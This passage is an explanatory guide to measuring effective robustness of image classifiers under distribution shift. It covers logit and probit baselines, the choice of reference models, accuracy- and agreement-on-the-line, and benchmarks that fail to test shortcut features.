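| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

CIFAR-10.1 replicates CIFAR-10's test set, as ImageNetV2 does ImageNet's. The logit scale fits slightly better than the probit scale, but there is little reason to prefer either on this evidence.

There is a theoretical argument for the probit, which follows from the model of image difficulty that Recht and colleagues offered as an illustration. On the probit scale, a classifier's accuracy in that model is simply z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), where s is its skill and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the image difficulties. Each classifier has the same skill on both test sets, so s can be eliminated from the two equations, which leaves

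z_OOD = √((σ²_ID + 1) / (σ²_OOD + 1)) · z_ID + (μ_ID − μ_OOD) / √(σ²_OOD + 1)

This is a straight line. Its slope is below 1 if difficulty varies more among the shifted images, and its intercept is negative if they are harder on average.

However, a good fit on the probit scale is weak evidence for this model. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that a fit of two straight pieces to the untransformed accuracies of 66 ImageNet models has an R² of 0.997, within 0.0004 of the probit line's, and suggests that the probit's success may be a coincidence. The choice between such curves hardly matters within the range of the reference models.

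### How extrapolation changes a score

Outside that range the choice can matter a great deal. Imagine four reference models that lie exactly on the invented logit line, with ID accuracies of 40, 50, 60 and 70% and OOD accuracies of 29.6, 37.8, 46.6 and 56.5%. A straight line through the untransformed numbers looks excellent. Its R² is 0.998, and it misses none of the four by more than half a point. But models A and B lie beyond the best reference model, and there the two fits diverge:

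| Fit | Expected at 80% ID | Expected at 90% ID | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scale | 67.9 | 81.4 | +7.1 | −5.4 |
| Untransformed, reference models from 40 to 70% | 65.0 | 74.0 | +10.0 | **+2.0** |
| Untransformed, with two more reference models at 80% and 90% | 68.7 | 79.0 | +6.3 | −3.0 |

B goes from clearly worse than expected to slightly better than expected, although nothing about B or the reference models has changed. Adding two more reference models at the top of the range restores the right sign, but B's score is still off by more than two points because a straight line can't fit the bend.

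The example assumes that the logit line is correct, which nobody can know for accuracies that no reference model has reached. Lines fitted to real data diverge in the same way. Recht and colleagues' best model scored 83% on ImageNet. At 80%, their untransformed line and Andreassen and colleagues' logit line both predict an ImageNetV2 accuracy of just under 69%. At 95%, the untransformed line predicts about 85% and the logit line about 90%. The logit line also has to reach 100% OOD accuracy at 100% ID accuracy, which would be wrong if, say, the shifted test set contained many labelling errors. It is safest to have reference models with ID accuracies both below and above that of the model under test.

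The scale also affects how the slope is interpreted. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares systems on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and on four new test sets, scoring the overlap between each system's answer and the correct one. The slopes are 0.92, 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36 on the untransformed scale, and 0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95 on the probit scale. A system near the top of the SQuAD scale has less room to improve there than on the harder test, so it can gain more points on the harder test even if its progress is slower in terms of odds. The untransformed slope of 1.36, which means 1.36 points gained on the new data for each point gained on SQuAD, therefore makes the gap appear to be closing fast. The probit scale improved the fit for the two test sets that the straight line fitted worst (R² rose from 0.91 and 0.89 to 0.94 for both), but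 slightly worsened it for another, from 0.97 to 0.96.

### Why the score is in percentage points

Step 5 converts the expectation from the logit scale used for fitting back to an ordinary accuracy. This makes the score easy to interpret and to compare with the raw gap, whereas few readers would find a score of 0.35 logits intuitive.

Converting deviations from the logit scale to percentage points makes them look smaller for models with accuracy near 100%. On the logit scale, A lies 0.35 above the line and B lies 0.32 below it, which is nearly the same distance, but in percentage points the deviations are 7.1 and 5.4. On the same line, a model with 99% ID accuracy has an expected OOD accuracy of 97.4%, so its effective robustness cannot exceed +2.6 points, while a model with 80% ID accuracy could reach +32. Small effective robustness in a very accurate model may therefore be a larger achievement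 than it looks, and it is worth also reporting the deviation on the logit scale when comparing models with very different accuracies.

### Which models belong in the fit

The expected accuracy depends on the choice of reference models. Taori and colleagues fit their line only to what they call standard models, which were not designed for robustness and had no training data beyond the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set. Including models with a successful robustness method would have moved the line up towards them and hidden part of the method's benefit. For the same reason, the model under test should be left out of the fit, particularly when there are few reference models.

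The models used for the fit should also cover a wide range of accuracies. To get this range, Andreassen and colleagues added several weak models from a standard machine-learning library to those already available. Shi and colleagues trained their own weak models on random fractions of the data.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) shows what happens without such a range. It studies image models that learn to copy a teacher model's attention, the pattern of which parts of an image the network combines. The training runs stopped at different times, and Ponnock asks whether longer training made the models more robust. Ponnock measures robustness by retention (OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy) and calls this effective robustness, acknowledging that the name conflicts with Taori and colleagues' definition.

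Robustness measured by that ratio had a correlation of +0.98 with training time over fifteen runs. Ponnock then fitted a line on the probit scale and measured robustness as the distance from it instead. The correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models went into the fit. Longer training had raised OOD accuracy, but by less than the line predicted from the rise in ID accuracy.

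The evidence is too weak to conclude that longer training made the models less robust. The largest reference set had only 24 models, all between 82.5% and 89.3% ID accuracy, and Ponnock warns that this range is too narrow to determine the line reliably. In one comparison, the models that copied attention beat conventionally fine-tuned ones by 0.018 probit units when the fit included all 24 models, and by 0.084 when it excluded the attention-copying models. The attention-copying models stayed ahead with every reference set Ponnock considered usable, but the size of their lead varied more than fourfold. Ponnock's main conclusions rely on pairs of models with nearly equal ID accuracy. The choice of baseline hardly matters for such pairs, because both models have nearly the same expected OOD accuracy and the one with the higher actual OOD accuracy is more robust under either definition.

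### The original study

Taori and colleagues collected 204 ready-trained ImageNet models and tested them under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with some robustness method, and 30 trained on substantially more data. (These add up to 194, so ten models are missing from the breakdown.)

Most of the conditions were synthetic. The results that matter most here are for what they call dataset shifts, natural shifts in which the test images come from a different collection. They fitted a separate line to the standard models for each:

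| Shifted test set | Contents | r² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs in all 1,000 classes | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 shared classes | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 video frames in 30 broad categories | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 YouTube frames in 24 broad categories | 0.83 |

Taori and colleagues attribute the looser fit on YTBB-Robust to categories that don't correspond well to ImageNet's, and to the small size of the video test sets. The categories are also easy for models to recognise in ordinary ImageNet images. The plotted ID accuracies for YTBB-Robust range only from about 95% to 99%, which leaves little variation for fitting the line.

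Most robustness methods had effective robustness close to zero on dataset shifts. CutMix, a typical case, pastes patches of one training image into another. It raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −1.1, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but by slightly less than expected from the ImageNet gain. AugMix and mixup, which also alter or blend training images, both scored −0.5.

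YTBB-Robust was an exception. Training ResNet-50 on greyscale images gave +6.9 points there, and training it on heavily compressed images gave +5.4. The same two models scored only +0.5 and −0.2 on ImageNetV2. Either these methods help with something particular to video frames, or the poorer fit on YTBB-Robust exaggerates the benefit.

The models that most clearly beat the line on ImageNetV2 had learned from much more data:

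- A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored +2.1.
- Several ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram images scored about +1.5.
- EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million images from a private Google collection called JFT, scored +1.1. The line predicts a loss of 8.6 points for a model this accurate, and it lost 7.5.

These gains are small, and the standard models range from −0.9 to +1.0. But the only standard models that scored above +0.5 were less accurate than ResNet-50, so the three results stand out from those of comparable models.

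Training on more data did not always increase effective robustness. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million JFT images had an effective robustness of −0.23, against +0.01 for an ordinary ResNet-101. Several models pretrained on the full 21,841-class version of ImageNet also fell below the line, one of them by 1.35 points. Dataset size alone therefore doesn't explain why some models are above the line, and Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may play a part.

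The scores were far larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Models trained on more data scored up to +29.1 points, though Taori and colleagues caution that the extra data may have included such renditions. Even without extra data, one model trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored +11.2. DeepAugment distorts training images by running them through a deliberately damaged neural network. Near-zero scores on ImageNetV2 therefore do not rule out benefits on other kinds of shift.

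### Less data of the same kind

To study the effect of data more directly, Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of the ImageNet training set. In one experiment they kept a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of the images. In another they kept all the images from only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes, and tested every model on the same 125 classes. The models trained on less data were less accurate, but on ImageNetV2 they fell on the same line as before, so they were no less robust than expected for their accuracy.

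Miller and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where they trained models on between 1% and 80% of the images and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, another repeat of the test set. Changing the network size, optimisation settings or length of training also moved models along the line, with an R² of 0.99 in each case. Subsampling is therefore a convenient source of reference models. A developer with only a few strong models can train weaker versions on fractions of the same data to fill in the lower part of the line.

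The result about training length holds for models trained from scratch. Andreassen and colleagues followed models pretrained on a large dataset as they were fine-tuned on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Partway through fine-tuning, these models rose above the line. Their ID and OOD accuracy both kept improving after that, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicted, and on ImageNetV2 the advantage had disappeared by the end. So, unlike a model partly trained from scratch, a partly fine-tuned model would be a poor reference model.

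The subsampling experiments leave open whether more data can improve robustness, because they only cover random reductions of a single dataset. A larger collection from the web differs from ImageNet in content as well as in size. Taori and colleagues also think extra data might start to improve robustness only once ID accuracy is nearly saturated, which would happen with training sets larger than any subset of ImageNet.

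## Checking that the reference models follow one trend

Least squares fits a line to any set of points, even if the points follow no trend. An effective robustness score is only meaningful if the reference models lie close to their line, and sometimes they don't. Camelyon17 is the tumour-detection dataset in WILDS whose OOD test images come from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues trained a range of models on it, and those with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 95%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line to neural networks from the same collection. That line predicts an OOD accuracy of about 75% for a model with 95% ID accuracy, so these ordinary models would get effective robustness scores from about −25 to +20 points.

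### Where the line holds

The name "accuracy on the line" comes from Miller and colleagues, who looked for linear trends across more than 3,000 trained models. The collection ranged from old methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, to convolutional networks and vision transformers. On the probit scale, many shifts gave a very close fit:

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
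|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered household objects) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
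| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst-performing region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | New camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Older theory does not predict such precision. It bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, so OOD accuracy could lie anywhere in a band around ID accuracy. The observed accuracies instead fall close to a line, which is usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

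Miller and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10.2 experiments on CINIC-10, fog, YCB-Objects and FMoW. They again found that changing the architecture, training length or amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it. On shifts like these, a reference set can safely mix very different kinds of model. The iWildCam models trained from scratch are a much weaker basis for a baseline, because their line leaves almost half of the variation in OOD results unexplained.

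### Shifts without a single line

Camelyon17 models with similar ID accuracy vary widely in OOD accuracy. This spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so randomness between runs does not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread without removing it. The researchers suspect the spread arises partly because images from one slide or hospital resemble each other, so the dataset contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. To test this, they built artificial versions of CIFAR-10 from many altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy became more variable, and the effect was much larger when the repetition was in the test set than when it was in the training set. If the same is true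 of Camelyon17, adding images from new hospitals would help more than adding images from the same hospital.

Models tested on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise also follow a linear trend only loosely, with an R² of 0.44. This is surprising because Gaussian noise is among the simplest corruptions to describe: a random number added to each pixel value. The fit can also depend on the dataset, since every corruption compared across the two datasets gave a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

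In a third pattern, the models follow two lines instead of one. Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on iWildCam follow a different trend from models trained on iWildCam alone, and even the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during fine-tuning affects the trend. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, however, fine-tuned models fall on the same line as the others. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helps models handle varied camera angles, which is useful for new camera traps but not for FMoW's satellite images, which are all taken from above.

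Pretrained models can also follow a different trend without fine-tuning. When ImageNet models classified CIFAR-10 images directly, they formed a separate line that was closer to the diagonal but still below it. This suggests that the repeated test sets are somewhat harder for current models, whatever their training data.

The trend bends on ImageNet-A, which was built by downloading many labelled photographs and keeping those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, for 200 classes). Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. They therefore fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. A single line would be too shallow above the bend, so the best models would appear robust because of how the images were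 chosen.

The bend also makes the test set look harder than it is. Taori and colleagues mention a similar case, a language test called SWAG whose makers filtered out questions that existing models could answer. When SWAG was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

Finally, making a model worse can move it off the line. Miller and colleagues point out that as a model guesses at random more often, its accuracies move along a straight line on the untransformed scale, which is a curve on the probit or logit scale. For example, suppose the line on the logit scale has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5, and a ten-class model on it has 90% ID and 81.4% OOD accuracy. If the model guesses on half of all examples, its accuracies fall to 50% and 45.7%. The line predicts 37.8% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so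 guessing gives the model an effective robustness of +7.9 points.

### Why accuracies fall on a line

Two theories say when to expect a line, and each suggests something to check.

Miller and colleagues start from a simple problem with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. One class is centred on a point μ and the other on −μ, and both have the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

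ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Substituting the new values gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line on the probit scale, with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers but is tiny when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With d = 100,000 and β/(γσ) = 0.5, for example, their bound puts a classifier within 0.005 probit units (less than 0.2 percentage points) of the line with 95% probability.

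The result holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that hurts some of them much more than others. A pretrained model can also end up above the line if its pretraining data contains information about the shift.

It also requires the shift to preserve the shape of the data's covariance, which describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. If the shift multiplies the whole covariance by one number, every classifier's probit accuracy falls by the same factor and the line survives. Adding equal noise to every input breaks it. Suppose one feature has class centres at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has centres at ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Two classifiers that each use one of these features are equally accurate until the noise arrives:

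| | Uses the large feature | Uses the small feature |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| OOD accuracy, all variances 25% larger (%) | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| OOD accuracy, noise with standard deviation 0.5 added to both features (%) | 81.4 | 57.8 |

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 by replacing the ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. That is good evidence that covariance matters, although 0.93 is still well short of the 0.99 for fog. The theory has other limits. It covers only linear classifiers, and its line has no intercept, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy would lose nothing under any shift. (The argument has been extended in one direction: *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) cites a proof of linear trends for random features models, a simplified kind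 of neural network.)

The other theory makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Mania and Sra, in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that models tend to get the same examples right. Imagine three models with ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80%, each of which gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The second model's lead over the first comes from one tenth of the examples, and the third's lead over the second comes from another tenth. If both groups of examples are 20% more common in the shifted data, each lead grows to 12 points and the three models stay on a straight line. (An earlier sketch, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), similarly treats a test set as a mixture of easy and hard images.)

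The argument needs two conditions, and Mania and Sra show with examples that neither is enough alone. If the shift makes the first group four times as common and removes the second, the three models could score 50, 90 and 90%, which do not fall near a line. If the models make their mistakes independently, even a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 could produce scores of 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6%.

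Both conditions can be measured. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger wrong on less than 9% of images, and in about three quarters of the pairs on less than 5%. If two models with 60% and 80% accuracy made their errors independently, the figure would be 12%. The shift was measured by comparing how often each pattern of right and wrong answers from three models occurred on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2. For every combination of three models and every pattern in which the three did not all agree, the frequency on ImageNetV2 was between 0.69 and 1.38 times the frequency on ImageNet, give or take less than one percentage point.

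With these values and at most 5% of examples that only the weaker model gets right, three models with 60, 70 and 80% accuracy must lie within 4.2 points of some straight line. The real models are much closer than that, all within about one point of the probit fit. The theory therefore explains why the models roughly follow a line, but not why they follow it so closely. It also implies that models might leave the line if they succeed on different examples from the reference models. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP is one such model.

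### Trends that slope downwards

A model can gain ID accuracy by learning a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training source but not elsewhere. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly 90% of the time everywhere, while the background does so 95% of the time in the training source and 30% of the time in the shifted data. The more often a model relies on the background instead of the shape, the higher its ID accuracy and the lower its OOD accuracy.

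In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such trends on Camelyon17. They took ten copies of a network that differed only in the random seed used in training, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every copy, ID accuracy and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as retraining went on. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained classifiers with a method that pushes each one to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, and as ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell.

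Teney and colleagues could make the pattern disappear by changing which models they included. When they kept only the classifiers retrained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band with no downward trend. The networks differ in overall OOD accuracy, which hides the trend within each network, and fixing the training length removes most of the variation in ID accuracy. Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. They criticise a benchmark study that tuned every method for ID accuracy and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the methods had an ID accuracy of 98–99%, so the study was very unlikely to find a correlation.

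The clearest Camelyon17 results come from classifiers trained to be unusual, which few people would use as reference models. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five other datasets, using ordinary training and common variants of it. They say it is hard to estimate how often such correlations occur in practice.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can turn a rising trend into a falling one. They used a version of FMoW in which the region of the world is correlated with the label, added label noise with probability 0.5, and fine-tuned more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted the noisy training labels perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Without the noise, the trend was positive despite the spurious correlation. It was also positive, though weaker,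 for networks that were trained on noisy labels but did not fit them fully, for example because training stopped early.

Their explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant "nuisance" features to memorise a wrong label, because the features that determine the true label can't help. A shift in the nuisance features then changes the model's predictions. More data can make this worse. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger noisy training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise.

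Label noise with probability 0.5 is extreme compared with the error rates of a few per cent that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for popular test sets, and Sanyal and colleagues deliberately built the correlation with region into the data. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that ordinary FMoW baselines are wrong. It does show that a close fit, such as the R² of 0.984 for FMoW, depends on how the models were trained as well as on the pair of test sets, and may not hold for models trained on noisier labels.

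A downward trend makes effective robustness hard to interpret even if the fit is good. If the line falls by two OOD points for each extra ID point, a model that gains one ID point and no OOD accuracy gains two points of effective robustness. The score would reward a model for not getting worse, which may be fair if the aim is to resist the spurious correlation, but readers need to know that the baseline slopes downwards. (Some test sets that follow a rising line overall also contain subsets on which the trend is reversed.)

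### Checking for a line without OOD labels

All of these checks need labelled OOD data, which can be expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to check for a line with unlabelled data. The agreement between two models is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. If the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of them also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and if the accuracies are scattered, the agreements are too.

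The procedure is as follows:

1. Run several neural networks on the ID test set and on unlabelled OOD data.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate the agreement on each set and convert it to the probit scale.
3. Plot OOD agreement against ID agreement and fit a line.
4. If the fit is close, use its slope and intercept to convert each network's ID accuracy to an estimated OOD accuracy.

Baek and colleagues also have a refined version of step 4 that uses each network's own agreement with the others. The last column shows its average error:

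| Shifted test set | Slope and R², accuracy | Slope and R², agreement | Error of estimated OOD accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, 0.999 | 0.857, 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.999 | 0.839, 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, 0.997 | 0.972, 0.993 | 2.1 |
| FMoW | 0.952, 0.998 | 0.954, 0.995 | 1.3 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, 0.738 | 0.411, 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.226 | 5.5 |

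The agreement plot correctly shows which two datasets lack a good linear fit. A close fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate, though. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement R² is 0.996, yet the estimates are off by almost four points on average because the two slopes differ.

Agreement is therefore better for checking whether there is a line than for replacing the accuracy line. For a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the accuracy line predicts 68.7% on ImageNetV2 and the agreement line predicts 70.7%. This two-point difference is as large as the best effective robustness scores that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2. The simple version of step 4 also can't find a robust model, because it assumes that every model lies on the line. Measuring how far a model is above the line still requires OOD labels.

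The matching slopes also seem to depend on the kind of model. Baek and colleagues did not find them for random forests, nearest neighbours or linear models trained directly on images. The networks need not come from separate training runs, however. Checkpoints from a single run were enough to estimate OOD accuracy to within 2.2 points on average for CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 for ImageNetV2.

Foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, need more care because copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may make nearly the same mistakes and so agree too often on OOD data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways to make the copies differ: random starting points for the final layer, different orders of the training examples, and different subsets of them. Only random starting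 points reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. For classifiers built on CLIP and tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimated OOD accuracies had an average relative error of 15% with random starting points, 37% with different orders and 36% with different subsets.

With the other two methods, the agreements for the CLIP classifiers still formed a clear line, but it was too close to the diagonal. A developer who looked only at R² would accept that line and conclude that the shift does little harm. The method also failed to give reliable predictions for pretrained models used without fine-tuning. It did work across language models of different origins, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, which shared one accuracy line and a matching agreement line after fine-tuning on the same task.

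If the aim is only to rank models, simple agreement may be enough. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations between agreement and OOD performance of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of cell images. The models' confidence was badly miscalibrated on both datasets, which under earlier theory would have been a reason to expect the method to work poorly.

### A checklist for the baseline

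1. **Plot all the reference models.** Use logit or probit axes, give each model family and type of pretraining its own colour, and connect checkpoints from the same training run. A bend, a second line or a vertical band is easy to see on such a plot and easy to miss in a table. If some classes are much more common than others, *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, suggests also plotting macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight.

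2. **Look at the residuals in percentage points.** A high R² can hide large misses. For the 66 ImageNet models, Mania and Sra report that a line through the untransformed accuracies has an R² of 0.988 but misses one model by 4.4 points. On the probit scale R² is 0.998 and the largest miss is 1 point. An effective robustness of +2 would be unremarkable against the first line and unusual against the second. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ordinarily trained models stay within one point of the line on shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and FMoW, which is a reasonable standard for a good baseline.

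3. **Calculate R² within the accuracy range of interest.** R² depends on how much the models differ as well as on how well the line fits. If the typical residual is 1 point and OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is 0.996. If all the models are similar and the standard deviation is only 1.5 points, the same residuals give an R² of 0.56. A low value over a narrow range may therefore be harmless, whereas a high value over a wide range may say little about the few strong models that matter. The residuals near the accuracy of the model under test settle the question in both cases.

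4. **Fit each model family separately.** If the lines differ by more than the residuals, a single line is the wrong baseline. The choice between them depends on the question. To find out whether pretraining helps, compare pretrained models with the line for models trained from scratch. To compare two ways of fine-tuning, use the line for pretrained models.

5. **Find out how the test images were selected.** If a particular model helped to choose them, as ResNet-50 did for ImageNet-A, expect a bend at that model's accuracy and fit the two sides separately.

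If the reference models still scatter, it is better not to report effective robustness. Instead, the report can include the scatter plot with the ID and OOD accuracy of every model, which Miller and colleagues recommend even when the line fits well. It can also state R² and the largest residual to show why there is no baseline. A training change can still be tested by comparing the same model with and without it. On a dataset like Camelyon17, this takes several training runs of each version, because two runs of the same model can differ by more than the effect of the change.

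## Checking that the shifted test set tests the failure of interest

Reference models can follow a line almost perfectly on a test set where the shortcuts they rely on still work. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-50 scores within a point of its expected accuracy. But *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that ImageNet models, from ResNet-50 to much larger ones, rely on watermarks to identify cartons. Adding a transparent watermark to ImageNet's test images lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. ResNet-50's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 doesn't reveal this weakness, because that test set leaves the link between watermarks and cartons largely intact.

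### When a shortcut does harm

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for testing methods meant to help models cope with new domains, such as a new location or drawing style. With careful tuning, ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, did as well as the best specialised methods. This may be because these tests don't penalise shortcuts either. Ordinary training can use any shortcut that works on the training data, so it should have done badly if the tests penalised shortcuts.

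Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most domain generalization benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that they are intended to test robustness to spurious correlations but their OOD data contain no harmful change in those correlations. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If most patients with a collapsed lung at a second hospital also have a tube, the model will do well there too, and the test will not reveal that it misses untreated patients.

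The argument distinguishes spurious features from stable ones, whose link to the label holds everywhere. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the link between spurious features and the label reverses on the OOD data, or if its signal there becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

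A small example shows how weak is weak enough. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. The stable feature equals a·y plus noise, and the spurious feature equals b·y plus noise, where both noises are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. On the shifted data a stays the same and b changes to b′. The best linear classifier for the training distribution weights the two features by a and b, and its accuracies are

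ID accuracy = Φ(√(a² + b²))

OOD accuracy = Φ((a² + b·b′) / √(a² + b²))

A classifier that uses only the stable feature has an accuracy of Φ(a) on both. The shortcut therefore lowers OOD accuracy only if

b·b′ < a·(√(a² + b²) − a)

With a = b = 1, the threshold for b′ is 0.41. ID accuracy is 92.1% with the shortcut and 84.1% without it, and OOD accuracy depends on b′ as follows:

| b′ | OOD accuracy with the shortcut (%) | OOD accuracy without it (%) |
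|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.41 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 (full reversal) | 50.0 | 84.1 |

At b′ = 0.7, the classifier with the shortcut loses 3.6 points to the shift and the one without it loses nothing, but the classifier with the shortcut is still more accurate on the shifted test set. On a benchmark with this shift, models that use the shortcut would have the highest ID and OOD accuracy, so OOD accuracy would rise with ID accuracy. Below the threshold, the models with the highest ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy than models that don't use the shortcut, and Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line then disappears.

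That conclusion depends on which models are in the plot, however. Suppose the shortcut is useless on the shifted data (b′ = 0), and four models all give it the weight that is best for the training data, but differ in how well they pick up the stable feature:

| Strength of the stable feature (a) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy without the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 58.8 | 69.1 |
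| 1.0 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| 1.5 | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| 2.0 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 97.7 |

A straight line fits these models on the probit scale with an R² of 0.997, even though each would do better on the shifted data if it didn't use the shortcut. Effective robustness works well here, because a model that ignores the shortcut and scores 93.3% on both test sets is about 15 points above the line. A rising line can therefore mean either that the shift in the test set is too mild or that all the reference models use the shortcut.

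### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend prioritizing the few that don't, and looking for new test data in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the links between features and labels.

ColoredMNIST is built to meet the condition. As *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* explains, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. Each digit is also red or green. In the usual version, colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. A model that uses only colour would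 average 85% on the training domains and score 10% on the test domain.

Even this test depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a training domain in which the colours were mostly reversed, and accuracy in the worst domain came much closer to accuracy in the typical one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used a version of ColoredMNIST with different settings. With 500 training images, a model trained the ordinary way scored 13 points below one that saw the digits in grey, but with 2,000 images it was only 3 points behind.

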